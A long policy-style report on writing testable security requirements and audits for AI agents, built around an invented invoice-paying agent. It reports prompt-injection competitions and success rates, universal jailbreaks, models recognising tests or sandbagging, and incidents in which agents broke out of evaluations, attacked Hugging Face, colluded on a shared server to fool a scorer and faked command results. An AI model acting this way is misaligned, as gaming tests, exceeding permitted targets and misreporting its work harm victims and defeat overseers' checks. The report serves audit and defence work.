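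The total possible loss is harder to see when the agents belong to different companies. If the vendor has 1,000 customers with the same cap, its agents could together lose $50 million a day, but each customer's own assessment would show at most $50,000. Only the vendor or a regulator could add up the figures, so the vendor should get its own grade for anything that all the copies share, such as a model update.

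Agents can also form a chain. One agent might keep the list of suppliers' bank details while another pays the invoices. The first can't spend money, and an assessor who looked at it alone might put it in category 4. But if an attacker gets it to change an account number, the second agent will send payments to the wrong account. The assessor would have to grade both agents together.

### Authority instead of autonomy

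Some of the difficulty comes from grading systems by autonomy. An auditor can more easily check an agent's authority, meaning what it is permitted and technically able to do. The bank can confirm the payment limit in minutes, but it is harder to tell whether a clerk reviews a request before approving it or approves it out of habit. One could therefore argue that a standard should grade systems by risk and authority instead of risk and autonomy.

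However, severity already depends largely on authority, because the invoice agent's possible loss depends on its payment limit. A matrix of severity against authority would therefore count the payment limit twice. It would also ignore whether anyone can stop a bad payment, so an agent whose payments go out immediately would get the same index as one whose payments wait a day for a careful reviewer.

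The military standard partly avoids the choice, because its control categories combine autonomy, authority and the presence of backup safeguards. Reavis mentions another CSA method that gives separate scores for autonomy, access permissions, how critical the system is and how far the damage could spread. With separate scores, an auditor can see exactly what changed, but someone has to decide how much each score counts.

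The most practical standard that outsiders can audit would probably use authority to determine severity and keep the second axis for people's ability to intervene. The operator would have to prove that ability, for example with the results of planted invoices. Without such proof, the agent would stay in category 1, and the company could lower its index only by reducing the amount it can lose.

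## How is a security requirement written so that it can be tested?

A testable requirement names who must comply, states a condition that an examiner can observe or measure, describes the test, and sets the passing result. An examiner can test many of an agent's limits, such as which websites it can reach, by checking the settings and trying to get past them. But an agent may obey a hidden instruction on some attempts and not on others, so the examiner needs many trials to test for this. Even a perfect result shows only that the failure rate is probably below some figure.

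### The European standard

A legislator looking for a standard to make binding could start with EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Its requirements fill only six pages and cover an AI system's design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. ETSI groups them under 13 principles, such as securing the supply chain and monitoring the system's behaviour. ETSI (2026) called the standard "mature" when announcing it in January, but none of the provisions deals specifically with agents.

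The duties fall mainly on developers, system operators (organisations that put an AI system to use) and data custodians (those that control what happens to the data). One organisation can have several roles. In the invoice example, the vendor is a developer because it adapted a rented model, and the company that pays the invoices is a system operator and probably also a data custodian.

The 13 principles contain 72 numbered provisions. ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. By a simple count, 45 provisions contain only "shall", 23 contain only "should" and four contain both. A company could therefore claim to meet the standard while ignoring almost a third of the provisions, including the ones that recommend using independent security testers, searching logs for signs of an attack, and building in ways for people to oversee the system.

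A provision that says "shall" may still be impossible to test. One testable provision requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they supply. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so an examiner can recalculate it and compare it with the published one. Another provision requires AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks" without specifying how many attacks or how skilled the attackers are. An examiner who read this literally would probably fail every agent built on a current language model, while one who read it generously would pass almost all of them. A third provision requires operators to apply controls to the risks they find, but lets them consider cost and their own tolerance for risk, so a company that tolerates a lot of risk needs few controls.

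ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives examples of how to carry out the provisions. A second ETSI document, TS 104 216, is meant to explain how to assess whether a system meets them, but techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reported in January 2026 that it was still in development. Without it, examiners have to devise their own tests.

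US agencies may eventually get more exact requirements from NIST, whose SP 800-53 catalogues security controls for federal systems. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays of these controls for AI, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls adapted from a standard baseline. As of 20 October 2026, NIST had released a draft outline only for predictive AI, according to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. The overlays will focus on confidentiality, integrity and availability, so they may do more to protect agents from hijacking than to stop them from attacking outsiders.

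### Rewriting one provision

Under provision 5.4.2-1 of the European standard, operators "shall log system and user actions" to help with compliance, investigations and repairs. ETSI doesn't specify what details to record, how long to keep them or who may change them. The company with the invoice agent could write down once a day that the agent had run, and claim to comply. A testable version might have these four parts:

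- **Subject:** The company that operates the payment agent
- **Condition:** shall record every payment the agent orders, with the time, the amount, the receiving account and the invoice behind it, and shall keep the records for two years in a form that reveals any later change.
- **Test:** The examiner compares the log with the bank's own list of payments for the last quarter, then changes an old entry in a copy of the log and runs the company's integrity check on it.
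- **Pass mark:** Every payment matches, and the check finds the change.

The test uses the bank's list because the company can't edit it. The examiner doesn't need to sample, because 200 payments a day comes to at most about 13,000 a quarter, and a short program can match them all.

Hashes can show whether someone has tampered with the log. The software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash. If someone changes an account number in an old entry, its hash no longer matches, and correcting that hash makes the next one wrong, and so on to the end of the log. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the company should also send the latest one each day to an outsider, such as its bank.

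A log does little good if nobody reads it. Anthropic had records of its models' break-ins but found the first three only when it searched those records in late July, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth, from January, only in August. A mandate should therefore require developers to analyse logs, as ETSI already recommends, and set a deadline for doing so.

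### The invoice agent's other controls

The table applies the same method to four more controls. The company is the subject of each requirement.

| Control | Condition | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent has its own accounts, which no person or other program uses | Check 90 days of login records from the bank, the mail server and the supplier database | Every login to those accounts came from the agent's server |
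| Access | The agent can read the invoice mailbox and the supplier list and order up to 200 payments a day of up to $5,000 each, and nothing else | Log in as the agent, try to open every other system the company has, then order a payment of $5,001 and a 201st payment in one day, both to an account the company owns | Every attempt fails |
| Network | The agent's server can connect only to the mail server, the supplier database, the model's provider and the bank | From that server, try to reach 1,000 other addresses, using every type of connection it supports | No connection succeeds |
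| Shutdown | No payment leaves more than 60 seconds after an authorised employee orders a shutdown | Order 20 shutdowns at unannounced times while the agent works through a queue of test invoices | All 20 meet the limit, and the bank then refuses the agent's credentials |

All of these figures are invented, and a drafter would have to justify each of them. The right shutdown time, for example, depends on how fast the agent can pay. If it can order one payment a second, up to $300,000 could leave the account in 60 seconds. If the bank accepts only one payment a minute from the agent, the loss would be about $5,000. The possible damage is therefore hard to estimate from a shutdown limit unless there is also a limit on payment speed.

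The examiner should run the network test from the agent's own server because the paperwork may be wrong. In Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations, the instructions stated that the models had no internet access. An examiner would have discovered the error within seconds by trying to open a public web page from inside the evaluation environment.

### When inspection isn't enough

Inspection works for most of these controls because ordinary software enforces them and normally handles identical requests the same way. A language model, however, may respond differently when given the same invoice twice. Attackers can also word a hidden instruction in more ways than any examiner can try.

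If the agent fails each trial independently with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with a perfect result, an examiner sets this chance to 5% and solves for *p*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the answer is about 3/*n*, the same rule an examiner would use for an autonomy case.

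| Failure rate the examiner wants to rule out | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1% or more | About 300 |
| 0.1% or more | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% or more | About 30,000 |

If the agent failed once in 3,000 trials, the company could no longer show that the agent meets a limit of 0.1%, though the failure wouldn't prove that the agent exceeds it. To show that the agent meets the limit, the company would need about 4,700 trials in total with no second failure.

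The requirement should oblige a company to disclose every test, including any it abandoned, so that it cannot choose which to report. An agent that fails exactly 0.1% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If the company can repeat the whole test, it has a better than even chance of getting such a result within 14 attempts.

An attacker benefits from repetition too. If the attack success rate is 1%, then 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). Emailing an invoice costs almost nothing, so a 1% rate is poor protection for a bank account. To keep a fraudster's chance over 100 attempts below 5%, the company would need an attack success rate of about 0.05%, which would take nearly 6,000 trials without a successful attack to demonstrate.

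### Six runs in 141,006

Testers could easily miss a rare failure. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a tester would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such run, and a test of 300 runs would have just over a 1% chance.

This rate is less reliable than it looks because four of the six runs repeated one evaluation and attacked the same organisation, so they were not independent. Counting incidents instead of runs gives one in 47,000. After Anthropic found the fourth incident, which added a seventh run, it searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work and found no other case of similar severity. Seven runs among that many transcripts is a rate of one in 69 million.

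These rates vary so much mainly because they depend on how many harmless runs the reviewers include. A regulator would learn more from measuring how often a model causes harm when it has the opportunity. After the incidents, Anthropic built a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, and Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. At that rate, three runs would have had about a 99% chance of revealing the problem.

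A requirement for rare but serious failures should therefore have testers deliberately remove the barrier in a sealed copy of the environment and watch what the agent does. It is hard to think of the right situation beforehand. Anthropic admits that it had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

### The hijacking competitions

Two public competitions have measured how often people can hijack agents through prompt injection. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran one of them in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Participants tried to make agents built on 22 models carry out 44 kinds of harmful behaviour. They succeeded in about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts (3.4%), according to Gray Swan (2025).

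*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition with 13 models and a $40,000 prize fund. In its 41 scenarios, agents used tools such as email, worked on software or operated a computer through its screen. The attacker controlled one thing the agent would read, such as a message or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. A program checked the action, and a second judge scored the reply.

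The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2%. They hijacked every model at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models weren't consistently safer. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 140 of them for an even chance of hijacking Claude Opus 4.5 and about eight for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

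The real rates could be higher or lower. Participants saw the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, which few real attackers would. But they had only one message to cause it, and attacks that the agent's reply exposed usually didn't count. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper, and their companies helped design the scenarios. However, the organisers hid the models' names from participants, which makes favouritism less of a concern. The models date from 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to the newest ones.

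The result also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack privately and submit it for a verdict only if it looked promising. They submitted attacks 67,634 times, and 12.8% of those submissions succeeded, four times the rate when private tries are also counted. If a standard set a limit of 5% without defining an attempt, the same results could pass or fail.

### Fixed tests and new attacks

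Examiners would find it easiest to agree if they all used the same list of attacks, but the result depends as much on the list as on the agent. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the paper on the 2025 competition, presents a fixed test built from the competition's data. It reports an attack success rate of nearly 100% against every agent tested, although only 3.4% of the original attempts had worked. A list of weak attacks would be just as misleading, because it would make agents look safer than they are.

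A good list of attacks also goes out of date, because once it is public, a developer can train its agent to resist those attacks without making it much safer against new ones. Dziemian and colleagues cite defences with a reported attack success rate of 0% that attackers bypassed by adapting. In their own competition, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so participants didn't seem to be running out of ideas.

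The models used to compile the list matter too. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A regulator that collected its attacks from a weak model could give a strong model a test that is too easy. The organisers of the second competition keep most of the successful attacks private and plan quarterly updates, which helps, but they also give each participating developer the attacks on its own models. Developers can use these attacks to repair their models, but the attacks then no longer provide an independent test of those models.

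A requirement can specify the attacker's effort instead of the attacks. It might call for five skilled testers with two weeks each, full knowledge of the agent's instructions and permission to change their methods as they learn. Such testing is much closer to what a determined criminal would do. However, a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the competition's results, so two teams given the same time could reach different verdicts. A sensible compromise would be to require every agent to pass a fixed list of attacks, and then let the testers adapt.

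### Agents that recognise a test

The statistics are also valid only if an agent behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but otherwise fails 1% of the time. In 3,000 trials it would fail about three times, and the examiner would estimate the failure rate at 0.1%, a tenth of the real figure. If it recognised every test, it would pass all 3,000, whatever its failure rate in real use.

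Anthropic's incidents show that it is hard to know what a model believes about its surroundings. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was simulated. Anthropic at first thought this explained the attack, but when it later reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model was also more likely to admit possible harm when told that outsiders would not see its answers, so its own account of its behaviour is weak evidence for an auditor.

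Newer models did better, but their results are no easier to interpret. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved harmfully about 30% of the time in Anthropic's new tests. In a replica of the Mythos 5 incident, they behaved harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might be harmless in a real environment, or they might make the same mistake there as Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply outside the test.

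The invoice agent is easier to test realistically. The company can mix forged invoices into the ordinary mail, sent from outside addresses and requesting payment to an account it controls, so the agent would have little to distinguish them from real ones. But at ten a day, planting 3,000 invoices would take 300 working days. The examiner could run most of the trials in a copy of the system and plant perhaps 300 invoices in the live one over six weeks. If the agent failed noticeably more often in the live system, the examiner should reject the results from the copy.

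### A requirement for hijacking

A drafter could now write the ETSI provision on withstanding attacks as a limit for the invoice agent. The company would have to show that fewer than 0.1% of forged invoices cause a payment to an account that its staff haven't confirmed. To pass, the agent would have to withstand all 3,000 attempts by a team of five skilled testers who adapt as they go. This workload is realistic, since participants in the second competition averaged 585 attempts each.

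An agent that relied on its model alone would almost certainly fail. Attacks on the best model in that competition succeeded 0.5% of the time, and at that rate the testers could expect 15 successes. The company could pass by having its payment software block payments to every unconfirmed account, and an examiner could inspect that block. But a dishonest supplier whose account is already confirmed could still get a false invoice paid, so the company would need a separate limit and more trials for that case.

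## What does a security audit of an AI system involve?

A security audit of the invoice agent mostly means checking bank records, settings and logs, and trying to get a forged invoice paid. An audit of a frontier developer takes much longer because the developer runs many models at once and keeps most of the relevant facts secret. In both cases, the auditor's access limits how reliable the result can be.

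### The steps of an audit

The table shows an audit of the invoice agent from start to finish. The criteria are the invented requirements for the agent's log, accounts, access, network connections, shutdown and resistance to forged invoices, and the findings are also invented.

| Step | Evidence | A finding that would fail the company |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the scope and criteria | The company's list of agents, and the bank's list of credentials that can order payments | A second agent, missing from the company's list, pays from the same account |
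| Check the risk class and autonomy level | The bank's payment limits, and the times at which staff approved payments | The company claims that a clerk reviews every payment, but the clerk approved 200 in six minutes |
| Review documents | The access list, the vendor's contract and all past test results | The company left two abandoned tests out of its file |
| Interview staff | Separate conversations with the clerk, the IT manager and the vendor's engineer | The clerk on duty doesn't know how to stop the agent |
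| Inspect settings and logs | The live settings, the agent's log and the bank's list of payments | Fourteen payments on the bank's list are missing from the log |
| Repeat tests | Attacks saved from the company's own tests, and new ones | A forged invoice leads to a payment to an unconfirmed account |
| Grade the findings | The possible loss from each failure | One failure could empty the account |
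| Report | The draft, the company's corrections and the final text | The company withheld the vendor's test results, so the auditor can't confirm them |
| Verify the repairs | The failed test, repeated on the live system | The original forgery no longer works, but a reworded one does |

An audit can be accurate and still mislead readers if it examined the wrong system. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen. A developer may show auditors its best-behaved model while a riskier one runs elsewhere in the company. The tested settings may differ from the live ones. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous when combined. A developer may protect its public service well but store its model weights carelessly. Auditors should therefore consider the whole company, even when an audit covers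 only one system.

For the invoice agent, that can be as simple as asking the bank which credentials can order payments. The audit will still leave out the rented model, because it belongs to a developer that has no contract with the company. The auditor should state this omission in the report.

The auditor should check the claimed risk class early because it determines how much testing the audit needs. For example, if a clerk approves 200 of an agent's payments in six minutes, spending less than two seconds on each, the auditor should grade the agent as if nobody reviewed the payments.

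Documents show what the company intended, and interviews can reveal what its staff do. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic, it used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees, all of which came from Anthropic. An auditor should compare such evidence with outside records, such as a bank's payment records.

When repeating tests, the auditor has to use the same surrounding software as the live agent. OpenAI explains that this software, which it calls the harness, can change how a system uses tools and recovers from mistakes. The auditor should also write down the pass marks before seeing results, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards.

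Even a careful test may be a poor predictor of how a system behaves in other situations. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the specific settings tested. This is a bigger problem for a general-purpose model than for the invoice agent, which does one job that the auditor can observe.

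### Grades, reports and repairs

Certification bodies commonly divide failures into major and minor nonconformities. A payment to a thief's account would be major. It would probably be minor if the company forgot to send its bank the log's latest hash on two days out of 90, because the auditor could still check the payments against the bank's records. A single major failure should be enough to fail the audit. If the auditor averaged the results instead, an agent could score 19 out of 20 while failing the only check that protects the money.

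Brundage and colleagues want every report to state the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and the recommended repairs. The company may correct factual errors in the draft, and the auditor records any objections. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. The board should get the full report, and the public should get a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

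After the company repairs a fault, the auditor needs to test the repaired version, but this doesn't always happen. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that outside testing it had arranged confirmed this, but AISI couldn't properly test the final version. The repair may have worked, but an auditor in AISI's position should still list the finding as open, because only the developer has vouched for the repair.

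### What each kind of access can show

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | What the company has promised | Whether it keeps its promises |
| Use of the system from outside ("black-box" access) | Failures that testers can provoke | Rare failures, their causes, and other versions of the system |
| Internal documents and interviews | Who makes decisions, and whether staff describe the rules consistently | Facts that the documents omit and the staff don't know or won't share |
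| Live settings and raw logs | What the system can reach and what it has done | Actions that nobody recorded, or records that somebody changed |
| Model internals and versions without safeguards | The worst the model can do if its safeguards fail, and signs that it hides abilities in tests | How it will behave in every new situation |
| Continuous access to the whole company | Undisclosed models, and changes since the last inspection | Deception that also compromises the monitoring |

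The invoice agent's auditor needs the first four kinds of access. Inspecting the rented model's weights would add little if the payment software blocks every unconfirmed account.

An auditor of a frontier developer has more reason to look inside the model. A model may behave well only in tests it recognises, or it may sandbag, which means deliberately performing badly to seem less dangerous. The auditor can look for signs of both in the model's internal activity. The auditor may also need a version without safeguards, because testing the protected product can't show what a thief could do with stolen weights.

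This access creates a security risk. If an auditor's laptop held a copy of the weights, a thief could steal them. Developers can reduce the risk by having auditors work on site with company computers, or by dividing secrets among several auditors. Another option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where an auditor can run secret tests on a secret model without either side seeing the other's material. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and AISI have tried this, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

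The auditor also has secrets to protect, so the contract should forbid the developer from keeping the auditor's test material or training models on it.

### Four assurance levels

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor checked and how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

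| Level | Duration and cost | Main evidence | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Use of several versions of one system, some internal information and the company's own statements | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Partial access to the system's internals, samples of logs, decision records and interviews | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
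| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Full access to models, records and staff, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring, or collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Several independently chosen teams, unannounced inspections and checks of the hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could say that the company's own test results were reproducible and that it followed its release procedure. Neither conclusion would hold if the company set out to deceive the auditor. Auditors try to detect deliberate deception only at the two higher levels.

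Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought that with enough investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

The levels help a buyer or regulator see what a clean report does not rule out. They are preliminary, as the paper acknowledges, and someone still needs to measure how often two auditors with the same evidence reach the same conclusion. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so they could benefit from a larger market for audits.

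The scheme is also too expensive for most companies that use agents. The company with the invoice agent has annual revenue of $30 million, and even the cheapest AAL-1 audit would cost 1% of that. Costs would fall if the vendor paid for one thorough audit of everything its customers share. Each customer would then need an auditor only for its own bank limits, accounts and staff.

### What METR learned inside OpenAI

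The best public example of deep outside access is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They interviewed OpenAI's researchers and examined about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and the reasoning they wrote down.

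The investigators found that the attack began with AI agents trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents hacking tasks that couldn't be completed as instructed. The agents downloaded software from a shared server and found they could leave messages for one another there. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, much of it about how to fool the program that scored them. Many of the agents eventually attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

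The agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that counted as correct answers. They didn't rely on the codes because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained them. Hugging Face could hardly have learned this from its own records, which showed only the intrusion. The finding also matters for the repair, because blocking access to Hugging Face would have left the impossible tasks and the shared server in place.

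The agents had also falsified some of the evidence by faking the results of commands in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. The fakes METR found were small, obvious experiments, but its first search had missed the technique, and it couldn't rule out subtler cases. An auditor should therefore use a log that the agent cannot change.

METR's experience also shows why auditors shouldn't let a company choose the sample. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. METR asked for a broader set, and OpenAI supplied one based on a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

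To check the new set, the investigators took 100 messages at random and looked for the actions that had produced them. They found the actions for 93 messages and attributed another six messages to agents in the set. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the activity, although a result from 100 messages is consistent with anything from about 86% to 97%. The invoice agent's auditor can use the same method by choosing payments from the bank's list and looking for them in the agent's log, since choosing them from the log would never reveal a missing entry.

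METR was open about the limits of its work:

- OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. These excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion had spread and whether the planned repairs were adequate.
- The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident.
- They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. These agents made mistakes, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. METR couldn't exclude the possibility that they had lied.
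- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR wrote that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It also admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Few auditors are this candid, and the admission shows that refusing a fee doesn't make an investigator fully independent of a company that controls access.

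This was an investigation, not an audit, because OpenAI had no criteria to pass or fail. The agreement excluded questions about safeguards and repairs, which a security auditor would have asked first. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including of how training produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

### Why a management certificate isn't enough

A company may already have a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI. The standard requires an organisation to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, conduct internal audits and correct problems. It covers how an organisation manages AI, so the certificate doesn't show that any particular agent is secure.

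Suppose the invoice agent's vendor has such a certificate. The vendor has a written risk assessment that mentions prompt injection, a manager responsible for that risk, and minutes of a meeting where senior staff accepted it. The certifier can confirm all this without testing the agent with a forged invoice. The vendor also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers and, within the standard's rules, how much risk to accept.

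Good management still matters, as Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations showed. A mandate could reasonably require both a management audit, to see whether a company checks its test environments before using them, and technical tests, to see whether the limits on an agent work. Passing the audit shouldn't exempt a company from the tests.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI. An accreditation body can use it to decide whether a certifier is competent. But someone who can assess a management system may not know how to hijack an agent, so for technical tests a regulator would also want an accredited laboratory, normally under ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories.

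### Who is qualified, and who pays?

Auditing a frontier developer requires knowledge of AI testing, computer security and corporate governance, and sometimes of biology or other specialised fields. Few organisations have all of it, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole result. They also propose accrediting auditors and creating an oversight body that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the one that inspects US financial auditors. This body would first need a standard to judge auditors by, because no set of criteria for auditing frontier AI is both generally accepted and sufficiently detailed.

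The shortage of experts makes it harder for auditors to be independent, because many experts used to work for frontier developers and still own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares directly in the company they audit, and require others on the team to disclose theirs. They also want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, but would let recent employees do narrow technical work when nobody else can.

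Payment is the harder problem. A fee that doesn't depend on the result removes the most obvious incentive to be lenient, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that worked only for the five or so frontier labs, and earned the same from each, would get about 20% of its fees from each, which exceeds both limits. A regulator could avoid much of this conflict of interest by collecting a fee from developers and assigning the auditors itself.

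Changing auditors regularly also helps, because people who work together for years may stop asking awkward questions. In the US, the lead partner on a listed company's financial audit must hand over after five years. A similar rule for AI should probably apply only to the lead auditor, because a developer's systems take a long time to learn and replacing the whole team could remove the few people who understand them.

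An auditor that can be sued for any harm a model causes may refuse to examine the most dangerous models. Brundage and colleagues therefore favour limited legal protection for auditors who follow accepted practice, as long as victims still have somebody to sue. For example, the invoice agent's auditor should be liable if it reported a network test that it never ran, but not if it did the work properly and a thief later found a new method of attack.

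Illinois's annual audits begin in 2028 and will require more auditors. Universities are one source, since many researchers have the technical skills and could train on real audits. But CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that most evaluators are non-profits and quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian as saying the field needs a viable business model.

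### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic has so far gone further than OpenAI. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal tools, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They can't see customer data, confidential legal advice or, normally, the architecture of Anthropic's models.

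METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can remove only information that falls into narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

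Anthropic's choice of the consultancy Accenture as another evaluator is harder to defend. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and already had a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture may do good work, but if it upset Anthropic, it could lose their other business as well as the evaluation contract.

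OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo has a team of six for four months and will publish two reports, on training incentives and on whether OpenAI could detect a model working against it. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

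The restriction on conversations could matter a great deal, because staff often know about undocumented problems. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Employees who fear for their jobs will tell an auditor less, whichever account is correct.

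The size of these teams is another limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams with rotating staff. Small teams can still find faults. On 22 October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in three weeks in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. Finding none would have been only weak evidence that the monitoring was sound, because two people can try only a few of the ways an agent might evade it.

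## How long does an audit result stay valid?

An audit result describes an AI system as it was on the day the auditor examined it. For an AI agent, the result may be out of date within weeks. A regulator can give the result an expiry date, require a new assessment after a major change, approve some changes in advance, or have software withdraw the agent's permissions when the evidence behind them no longer applies.

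### How an agent changes without its owner

Suppose the invoice agent passed its audit in June and the company hasn't touched a setting since. By September the result could be wrong for any of these reasons:

- The vendor has switched to a newer version of the rented model. In the 13-model hijacking competition, more capable models weren't consistently safer, so an upgrade could make the agent easier to hijack.
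- The vendor has added a tool, such as a web search for checking suppliers' details. The agent now reads web pages, where attackers can leave hidden instructions.
- The agent has stored more notes. Many agents save facts from earlier work and feed them back to the model later. If a forged email in July led the agent to note that a supplier had changed banks, that note could misdirect a payment in September.
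- Attackers have found new methods. The agent is the same, but the auditor never tested it against them.

New models alone come out too often for a yearly audit to stay current. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days later, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (2026). If the auditor tested the agent running Fable 5 on 9 June and the vendor upgraded on 1 September, the certificate would describe a model no longer in use for the remaining 281 days of its year. The vendor could stay on the old version for a while, but would miss any security improvements in the new one.

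### A fixed expiry date

The simplest rule is that a certificate expires after a set period, such as a year. The date is easy to check, and nobody has to argue about whether a change was important enough to require a new audit. The auditor also returns even if nobody has reported a change, and can then catch new attacks and the slow growth of the agent's memory.

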